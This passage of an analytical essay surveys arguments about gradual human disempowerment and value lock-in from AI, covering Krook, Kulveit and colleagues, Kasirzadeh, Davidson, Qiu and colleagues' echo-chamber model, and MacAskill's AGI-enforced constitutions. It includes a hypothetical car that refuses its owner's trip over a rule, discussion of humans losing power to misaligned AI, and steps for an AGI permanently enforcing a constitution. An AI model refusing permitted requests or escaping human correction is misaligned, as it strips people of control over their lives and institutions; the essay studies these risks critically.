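Falling below the threshold is also not necessarily permanent, because the threshold applies to people who each decide alone whether learning is worth the effort. In the example, a government that paid half the cost of learning would lower the threshold without AI from 20 units to 10, and the country could recover from 18. Universities and compulsory training already work much like this. The loss would be permanent only if every institution able to pay refused. Sahoo (2026) predicts this in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*,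 arguing that rebuilding expertise would compete for money with better-performing AI, but gives no evidence from real budgets.

### Krook's argument

Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy irrevocably even to an AI that always acts in their interest. He starts from four assumptions:

1. People are autonomous, and nothing could make up for the loss of that autonomy.
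2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it is illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will resist letting people make them.

People who delegate decisions to algorithms lose the skills they no longer use, including critical thinking, which makes it harder to take those decisions back. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's life, as happened to the singer Britney Spears for 13 years.

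The first and third assumptions conflict. If nothing can make up for lost autonomy, it is logical to keep making one's own decisions and accept worse results. Krook could reply that people give up autonomy in pieces too small to notice, as they do when an app picks their next song. That is plausible, but the problem would then be short-sightedness, which people can sometimes correct.

Spears's case doesn't show that the loss is irreversible either. She kept touring and performing for years under the conservatorship, so she lost her autonomy but not her skills, and a court restored her autonomy in 2021. Krook concludes from the case that recovery can be slow. The case also suggests that recovery depends on someone outside the arrangement having the power to end it.

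Krook considers the objection that handing over decisions can be good for people. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. He responds by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. But a car can do all the driving and still go wherever its owner tells it to. The refusal comes from a rule that somebody chose, and a legislature could ban such rules without requiring people to drive themselves.

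His evidence for deskilling is weak. He relies partly on a survey of 319 office workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But self-reports of how hard people think don't measure whether they can still think critically, and the survey also found that the workers spent more of their effort checking and combining the AI's output.

Many skills have disappeared without making anyone less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which most people can do without because they have GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. But an institution may need a skill that its individual members don't. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then started again in 2015, partly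 because an enemy could jam or hack GPS. It could do so because the method was still in books and still worked, whereas medical knowledge goes out of date much faster.

Aviation shows that people can keep a skill they rarely use. Autopilots fly airliners most of the time, but pilots practise emergencies in a simulator every six to twelve months. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another model of AI use, describes people as building up a debt when they accept work from AI that they could not redo or check themselves, and treats this kind of practice as reducing that debt.

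Practice maintains only the skills it covers. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Airlines have since added such training. Regulators make every airline pay for regular simulator sessions, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping them.

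## How people could lose bargaining power in the economy, the state and culture

Airlines pay for simulator sessions because regulators make them, and regulators act partly because passengers can choose not to fly and voters can remove a government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken this kind of pressure on every large institution at once. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people in each, with no sudden takeover.

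In their account, people keep institutions working for them partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which limits how badly they can treat people. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, because no large society has ever run without human participation. Even without AI systems that seek power, people would lose this influence if AI did most of the work, and their votes and purchases would carry less weight too. AI could also make institutions better at harming people where they already profit from doing so.

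Being needed has not always protected people, though. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. Being needed gives workers bargaining power only if they can refuse to work, so the argument applies best to societies where people are free to strike, quit or move away.

### The economy

In the United States, household consumption makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour receives about 60% of that output. Most companies therefore need customers, most of whom need wages. A bakery that sells bad bread loses buyers, and a mine that keeps killing miners has trouble hiring. If software did the mining, the owner would no longer face that problem. Companies might also come to sell mainly to one another, as in Critch's production web, and would then lose less by disappointing households.

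People could lose economic influence without getting any poorer. Suppose households spend $70 of every $100 in an economy, and AI companies then add $600 of spending on data centres, robots and power stations. Households still spend $70, but that is now 10% of the total, so investors will mostly build what the AI companies want to buy.

Households could fall into poverty if they need the same resources as AI companies. If data centres push the price of electricity from 10 cents a unit to 40, a family's electricity budget buys a quarter of what it did. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, described a similar progression from unemployment to competition for resources in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this progression to the point where people cannot afford what they need to survive.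 Who could heat their home would then depend on prices, although nobody had decided to delegate that choice to an algorithm.

### What an hour of work would be worth

How far wages fall depends on how completely AI can replace a worker. Suppose a surveyor spends ten hours on a house report that sells for $300, so she earns $30 an hour. If AI becomes able to do the whole job for $2 per hour of her work, a report costs $20 to produce, and competition brings the price down to about that. A surveyor who still does everything herself then earns about $2 an hour, and no employer will pay her more, because the software does the same work for that amount.

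The limit on her wage is the market price of the AI's work, which can be higher than its running cost. While computers are scarce, companies might bid $25 for the amount of AI work that matches an hour of hers, and she could then earn $25 an hour too. As companies build more computers, the price falls towards the running cost of $2. The theory of comparative advantage explains why even a less productive person can gain from trade, so she may always have something to sell, but she might not earn enough from it to pay for her food.

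The result changes if AI can do only nine of the ten hours of work because a person still has to visit the house. The AI's part costs $18. If customers keep paying $300 and surveyors are scarce, a surveyor could earn up to $282 for the one-hour visit. But each surveyor can now complete ten reports in the time one used to take. Unless customers want many more reports, most surveyors will have no work, and they will undercut one another until an hour pays only what they could earn in another job.

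AI could therefore raise her wage for years, then eliminate it once a robot can also visit the house. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate such a path, in which wages rise before they collapse. Rising pay would then be poor evidence that workers are safe. AI might never fully replace some workers because customers want a human being, as they may with priests, nannies and footballers, but those customers would still need an income to pay them.

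Owning capital protects the surveyor better than a skill that AI might acquire. If she works 1,800 hours a year, a fall in her wage from $30 an hour to $2 costs her $50,400 a year. At a 5% return she would need about $1 million in shares to make up the difference, and at 10% about half a million. With savings of $20,000, even the higher return gives her only $2,000 a year. A society could become far richer on average while most of its members became much poorer, unless the government shared out the gains.

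### The state

Governments also depend on workers for taxes, on officials to carry out policy, and on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated security forces would carry out such orders unless someone had designed them to refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials might come to treat human judgment as inefficient or as a security risk. Elections could continue, but voters would find it harder to know what they were voting on.

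Workers lose bargaining power as taxpayers when their government comes to rely on AI companies for most of its revenue. Suppose a million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax, which gives the government $10 billion. If a tenth of them stop working for a year, it loses $1 billion. Now suppose four AI companies pay $9.5 billion in equal shares, and the workers pay only $0.5 billion in total. The same strike would cost the government $50 million, while the departure of one company would cost it about $2.4 billion. A finance minister who wants to keep the budget balanced will then give the company's concerns priority over the workers'.

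### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to governments that would rely on taxes from AI and argues that they would have less reason to look after their citizens.

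Some evidence supports this. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for other differences between them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and other benefits, without giving its citizens a vote. The government had reason to fear unrest, and automated policing might reduce that fear.

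However, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Oil exporters may have been less democratic for reasons that predate their oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one. But Venezuela was also a democracy with oil for decades before its government became authoritarian.

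Ownership may explain part of the difference. In later work with Jørgen Juel Andersen, Ross argued that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. If that is right, democracy may be less at risk in a state that taxes many private AI companies than in one that owns the only AI company, although the private companies would also have power.

The Gulf states also complicate the theory behind the comparison. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but have almost no political power. Citizens receive the benefits, although their labour matters much less. Legal status can evidently matter more than economic usefulness. But every oil state, including Norway, still needs many human workers, so none shows what happens to citizens when the state needs no one's labour.

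### Culture

Until now, cultures have depended on people to write songs, repeat rumours and join movements. This has limited how harmful a culture can become, because a movement that ruins its members eventually runs out of them. The Shakers, an American religious community that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Software could keep spreading a movement's beliefs by producing sermons, songs and recruitment messages, even if nobody who joined did well or nobody lived by those beliefs.

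AI could also replace people as friends, teachers and critics, which would remove some of the ordinary ways people learn that an idea is bad. This change might begin well before AI works alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, competition will spread the values their work expresses, even values that people working alone would not have chosen.

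The researcher Tom Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. But he argues that people would still be the audience and could pay for what they like as long as they have the money. Those whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

This underrates how much culture determines what people like. A teenager who grows up with an AI companion may not see a life full of AI companions as a failure. On the other hand, people have only so many hours a day to watch or read. If a small group could pay for enough good stories to fill those hours, other groups would gain little by producing a hundred times more.

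### How one loss weakens the other defences

People who lose bargaining power in one area usually turn to another for help. Suppose a port replaces its 2,000 dockworkers with automated cranes. The dockworkers can no longer strike, so they ask the city council to tax the port and pay them a pension. But the council now gets most of its revenue from the port, and the port's owner threatens to send the ships elsewhere. The dockworkers then try to win over their neighbours, but most of them get their news from an AI assistant run by the port's parent company. Each of these defences might have worked if the others had been intact.

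Kulveit and colleagues point out that if wages no longer support people, the state has to, so a failure of the state does more damage than before. Emergencies could also distract governments from people's shrinking role in the economy. In Sahoo's speculative scenario, set around 2049, governments pay relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role keeps shrinking. Elections still take place in the scenario, and the representatives approve what algorithms recommend.

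These links don't guarantee a total loss. Suppose an initial loss of 10 points of influence causes a further loss half as large, which causes another half as large again, and so on:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

The process stops at 20 points. If each round is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total reaches 100 and people have nothing left. The outcome depends on how strong the links are, which nobody has measured. The links can also work in people's favour, since well-paid workers can fund newspapers and campaigns, and an accountable government can protect wages.

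### Kasirzadeh's account of collapse

People in the port city lose their influence while everything keeps running. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different gradual process, in which society breaks down. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly.

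| | Sudden takeover | Accumulated harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | Many AI systems that do people's jobs |
| Spread | Rapidly, through almost every sector | Through groups of connected sectors | Through lost wages, tax payments and audiences |
| Last stage | Extinction or permanent ruin | A shock brings down a weakened society | People can no longer influence institutions or secure what they need |

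Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that a basic income would require. Fabricated videos have made people distrust almost everything they see, surveillance has made them afraid to speak, and criminals can hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

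Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis spreads, but not why recovery would be impossible. Covid-19 is an awkward example because trade and travel recovered within a few years. Connections also let undamaged regions send help, though a simultaneous attack on three continents would leave fewer undamaged regions.

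Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the complexity is real, and says regulators in different sectors should share data and look for warning signs, much as financial regulators do. She leaves the critical thresholds for other researchers to work out. Until someone does, a run of bad years could equally be leading to a collapse or be temporary.

The two gradual accounts need different evidence. To test Kasirzadeh's, researchers could measure whether power grids, banks and hospitals take longer to recover from shocks. Those measurements would be of little use for testing Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which services might become more reliable while people lose their say over them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* puts both under "gradual loss of control", which hides this difference. In *Why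 do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both for leaving out the public opposition that such changes would provoke.

### Whether votes and property would still protect people

Pensioners are the most familiar case of people who keep political power after they stop working. In many rich democracies they vote at high rates, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that influence does not come only from being useful at work, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody's work is needed, because today's pensioners have working children who vote, pay taxes and serve in the police.

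Davidson raises a similar objection about property. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest that income for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could create so many of them that their pay fell to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages at more than half. Davidson concludes that economic power would become highly concentrated among people, but that humanity as a whole would not lose it.

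This objection gives little reassurance to the surveyor with $20,000 in savings, but it is much stronger against the claim that everyone, including the owners, loses power. Kulveit and colleagues reply by citing Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Owners may struggle to keep their share as new industries replace old ones, or they may still legally own companies whose decisions they no longer understand.

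Owners also need a state that enforces their claims. That is already true today, but losing those claims is worse for someone who lives on dividends than for a worker, who can rebuild her savings from her wages.

British history partly supports each side. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it, so formal ownership does not guarantee real control. However, English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If owners of AI companies resisted as hard, the transfer of control would not be quiet or gradual.

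### AI that represents its owner

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could help people keep up. Each person's delegate would argue for her interests and work as fast as the systems on the other side. Davidson thinks such delegates could fix many of the problems of overseeing an automated state.

A tenant's delegate, for example, could find an illegal clause in her lease, compare 3,000 flats overnight and organise the landlord's other 200 tenants. This would be a real gain, since tenants rarely have time to do any of it. But the delegate would be using bargaining power the tenants already had because they pay rent. If none of them had an income, their delegates would have nothing to offer, however well they explained the situation. The landlord could also afford better delegates, unless a law gave everyone access to the same ones.

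AI delegates would protect people best while those people still have votes, wages or property to bargain with. Someone who lets a delegate decide everything might also stop understanding what it agrees to on her behalf, so she would need a way to check its work and replace the delegate.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Davidson doubts that all humans could lose power if researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and they would all have truthful AI assistants to tell them where events were heading. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes promises easier to enforce, and AI could help them reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration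 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Duvenaud disagrees that alignment would be enough. In the interview with Wiblin, he gave a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Both figures are subjective estimates, and Davidson calls his own notes very rough.

Truthful advice helps only people who are willing to act on it. A leader might settle for being rich and powerful for the rest of his life, even if his assistant warned him that AI would control everything after he died. Two governments might both want to slow down but fail to agree on which should give up more. Davidson's best case against his own view relies on similar behaviour. In that scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI, most customers prefer products that flatter them and play down distant risks, and the few customers who insist on the truth start fewer companies and own a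 shrinking share of the economy.

It also matters whether a government's AI obeys the president personally or follows the institution's rules and goals. Aligning the AI with its operator doesn't settle this. If it obeys the president, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. If it follows the institution, no individual may be able to change its course, and officials could end up approving its decisions as a formality. Neither arrangement gives ordinary citizens more control unless the law grants it.

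Davidson rejects the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned system might govern better and give them more of what they want. People can delegate extensively and remain in control as long as they can still change or dismiss the system, but his objection doesn't show that they would keep that power.

He also suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help them. But their power to respond may shrink as the evidence improves. In the invented country, a strike that would have cost the government $1 billion costs it $50 million by the time AI companies pay most of the taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still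 have a reason to care about their citizens.

An early law can outlast the conditions that produced it, but a later government can weaken it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment by about half.

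## How AI could fix beliefs, values and institutions in place

Alaska's governor could cut the oil dividend because the people who run a state can change its rules. Writers on lock-in describe two ways AI might make such changes rarer or impossible. Language models could repeat people's opinions back to them until everyone is sure of the same thing, and researchers can already look for signs of this. Alternatively, an AGI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely, whatever later generations want. Nobody can build such an AGI yet, but this kind of lock-in would be far harder to undo than the first.

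### A loop between users and language models

Companies train language models on what people write, and people then read what the models write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief, because people would count the same evidence twice. Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that a drug is dangerous. The company trains the next version on her conversation, and that version tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly her own, and becomes more certain. The company then trains the following version on her more confident statements.

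In their formal model, a group of users tries to estimate a number, such as the percentage of patients a drug harms. Each user takes a new and slightly inaccurate reading every round. An AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which each user then combines with her own readings. An estimate counts for more if its owner is more certain of it, but people and the AI may discount each other's certainty. The AI multiplies each user's certainty by *λ*₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by *λ*₂. A value of 1 means full trust, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of the stated certainty. With one AI and *N* − 1 users, the group never settles on the true number if

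(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1.

If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth.

The product of the number of users and the two trust values is the factor by which evidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so one unit of evidence grows to about 38 after ten round trips. New readings arrive at a steady rate, so they can never outweigh the early ones. With both values at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and each piece of evidence shrinks with every round trip. Each piece is still counted about five times in total, which makes the group overconfident, but early and late readings are overcounted equally, so their errors average out.

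The theorem proves that the group will be wrong, but not by how much. In the example with a product of 1.44, the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 1,100 independent readings. If a single reading is typically off by 10 percentage points, the group ends up off by about 0.3 percentage points. The loop is more dangerous when the early readings share an error, perhaps because everyone read the same flawed study in the first week. Later evidence would normally correct that error, but the loop would preserve it.

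Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak because 100 users can meet it with trust values only slightly above 0.1. This assumes the AI adds up its users' certainty. If it averaged that certainty instead, giving each user a weight of one hundredth, the product would equal *λ*₂, and users would have to trust the AI more than themselves to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data, both of which the model leaves out.

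They expect personalised models to shrink the echo chamber to a single user without removing it. But their formula makes a single-user echo chamber much harder to form. For one to form, *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ must exceed 1, so the user would have to trust the AI more than herself, or the AI would have to trust her more than itself.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language by having a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions, and the people revised their own after reading the summary. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions ended up clustered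 near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average started near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all the opinions were close to 0.9.

The simulation included no humans and introduced no new evidence, so the result may reflect the behavior of language models more than that of their users. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which networks of participants revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while networks that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

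Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through another website over a year. They listed the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with narrow clusters inside broader ones. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two concepts picked at random. It runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when none are related. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a cluster of about a thousand. The main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

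There were enough data to study three dates on which the website switched to a newer GPT version. After each switch, the trend in diversity bent downward by a statistically significant amount. Other influences usually change smoothly, so a sharp bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. The website usually switched some time after OpenAI released the version, which makes publicity around the release a less likely cause.

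Other results were weaker. Over the whole year, diversity on moral and political subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. One alternative measure of diversity went up for the last GPT-3.5 update. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date and several other factors. All six measures fell with each update, but only two falls were significant. Those two were about a tenth of a unit on scales that appear to be in standard deviations, which would make them small. One of the other four measures hardly moved.

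### Other explanations and later tests

The diversity score can fall because people ask about fewer subjects, even if their opinions remain just as varied. Someone who asks about abortion, immigration and taxes in March, then only about abortion in April, gets a lower score even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A new version of the model might also answer political questions more cautiously, so that people stop asking them. The diversity trend would then change at the release date even if the model had learned nothing from its users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why diversity fell, and call for randomised experiments.

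WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared them with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found enough differences to warn that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

Later studies test parts of the loop. Randomised trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models make people's writing more alike and influence the views people express. This is better evidence than WildChat that AI affects what people say, though people may express a view without keeping it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) suggests that beliefs are often harder to change than expressed views. It reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked repeatedly with AI, and found that their reported beliefs frequently did not change, though some people may have changed their minds too slightly to move the slider.

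Researchers also disagree about how alike the models are. Some had argued that different language models converge on similar answers even to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) challenges their main example and points out that the evidence lacks a matched human baseline. People might also give similar answers to the same prompt.

No study has yet followed a population through several generations of models, which would be necessary to observe the whole loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the loop's long-run consequences "genuinely unknown" and lists things that may weaken it, such as culturally diverse models and people's distrust of algorithms. Developers may be able to weaken it too. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to consider where evidence came from, so that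 a repeated report does not count as a new one. This reduced the amplification in a simulated loop.

A false belief can be corrected even when everyone shares it, as long as someone is free to test it. A hospital could run a trial of the nurse's drug, and doctors could act on the result. The loop makes people less likely to want a trial, but it doesn't give anyone the power to forbid one.

### A constitution that an AGI enforces

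An AGI that controlled the police and the army could forbid changes to a society's values and institutions. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They make no claim about how likely people are to build such an institution. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it would not have to be more intelligent than people.

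Suppose that a world government adopts a constitution under which software allocates all scarce medical care and no person may overrule it. MacAskill's essay for Forethought summarises how the government could make this permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building all police and military robots to obey it.
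3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

Written constitutions leave gaps, and later judges fill them with their own views. The stored AGI could answer questions the founders never discussed, much as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant. The government would also no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order, as Soviet special forces did in 1991.

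Copies protect the constitution against small errors as well as disasters. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing by accident between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies change, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the government would keep them on different continents.

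Storing an AGI's goals accurately does not stop them from changing as it learns. An AGI that runs hospitals, for example, has to learn about new diseases and treatments, and what it learns could shift its values if they are mixed in with its habits of thought, as a person's seem to be. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reported a related effect in 2025, when models' beliefs changed as they took in more text.

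Reloading the original AGI undoes any such change, but an AGI from 2060 would know nothing about the world of 2460, so someone would have to brief it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest loading several fresh copies, telling them the facts in different ways, and having them discuss the case. If the copies' answers differed at random, a majority vote could settle it. AGIs that had learned less would also supervise those that had learned more. Other AGIs would test the AGIs being supervised in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings.

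All this requires a solution to the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. An institution without serious rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check its AGI, and its founders might settle for an AGI that mostly shared their values. If researchers fail to solve even this version but companies keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect people to lose power to misaligned AI.

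### How low the risk of collapse would have to be

An institution that could last for millions of years would need an extremely low risk of collapse. If the chance of collapse is *p* every year, the institution has a 50% chance of surviving for

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.693 / *p* years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 |
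| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | About 1 million years | 99.9% |

The risk from natural disasters alone could exceed the limit in the last row. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation. That is about one in a million per year, so the institution would have to be safer than humanity is today. They think it could be, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which an AI civilisation with nuclear power would not need.

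A track record could not prove that the risk was low enough. If such institutions had run for a combined *n* years without a collapse, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk was below about 3/*n*. Showing that it was below 7 in 10 million would take more than 4 million of those years. The founders would have to rely on theory and simulated tests, and one mistaken assumption could undermine both.

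Uncertainty about the yearly risk that an institution will end makes extreme persistence more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 7 in 10 million. The average is about 0.9%, which would give the institution almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. But its chance of lasting that long is about 10%, because it will very probably survive if the lower risk is the true one. The chance of extreme persistence therefore depends mostly on whether such a stable institution is possible. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference by aliens.

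### MacAskill's other routes

MacAskill adds several ways people might control the distant future, some of which need no constitution. One is to live for an extremely long time. He imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Long life would help a ruler much more if AI also protected them from coups and revolts.

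Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported him, so he would not need to spy on it. Choosing the next generation's preferences could fix values in place even in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it could end that progress.

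People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could alter her mind so that no evidence would make her doubt and she would never want to reverse the change. MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead people who are not extremists to do something similar, to show that they reject views their community finds abhorrent.

Other developments would leave fewer events that could upset a ruler's plans. New inventions would stop disturbing the balance of power once there was almost nothing left to invent. AI could forecast droughts and diseases and warn leaders about their mistakes. A single dominant power would have no foreign enemies. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that every country kept its territory indefinitely. MacAskill suggests this could happen in space, where the first group to claim a star system might hold it for as long as it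 liked.

Several of these routes would leave a few people in control, as in the case Kaczynski considered. A dictator who lives for 10,000 years may make every decision himself, or delegate decisions to AI and take them back whenever he wants.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could start without all this technology. MacAskill describes a world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent institution.

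How long the government lasts depends on its chance of losing power at each stage. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the chance of losing power is always 10% per stage. After ten stages, or 10,230 years, the government has a 35% chance of still being in power. After twenty stages, or about 10 million years, it has a 12% chance. If the government instead learns from experience and halves the risk at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if AI helps its opponents more than it helps the government, each stage could be riskier than the last, and the government would probably lose power early.

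MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, if an observer now thinks the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, events this century would reduce the variance by a third if they moved the chance of the better outcome to either 79% or 21%. That would be a very large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

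This estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement, with no measurement or published calculation behind it, and it depends on his expectation that AI will develop very quickly. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gave a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, would start within ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Someone who expects slower progress should also expect a smaller fall in variance.

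### Whether the effects would wash out

The sceptics MacAskill is answering expect the effects of present actions to fade over time, but they usually make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent. He replies that another civilisation would probably replace humanity. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of space at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is at most about one in four. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect which civilisation occupied this part of space. It would matter much less for the distant future than people assume, unless humans could be expected to do better than their replacements. The same argument applies to preventing an AI takeover,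 since AI systems would probably build their own civilisation.

This argument shows that sceptics who worry about an AI takeover in the very long run already predict how good distant civilisations will be. They could avoid the inconsistency by giving up those predictions, so the argument does not establish that any particular effect will last. MacAskill needs mechanisms such as an AGI-enforced constitution to establish that.

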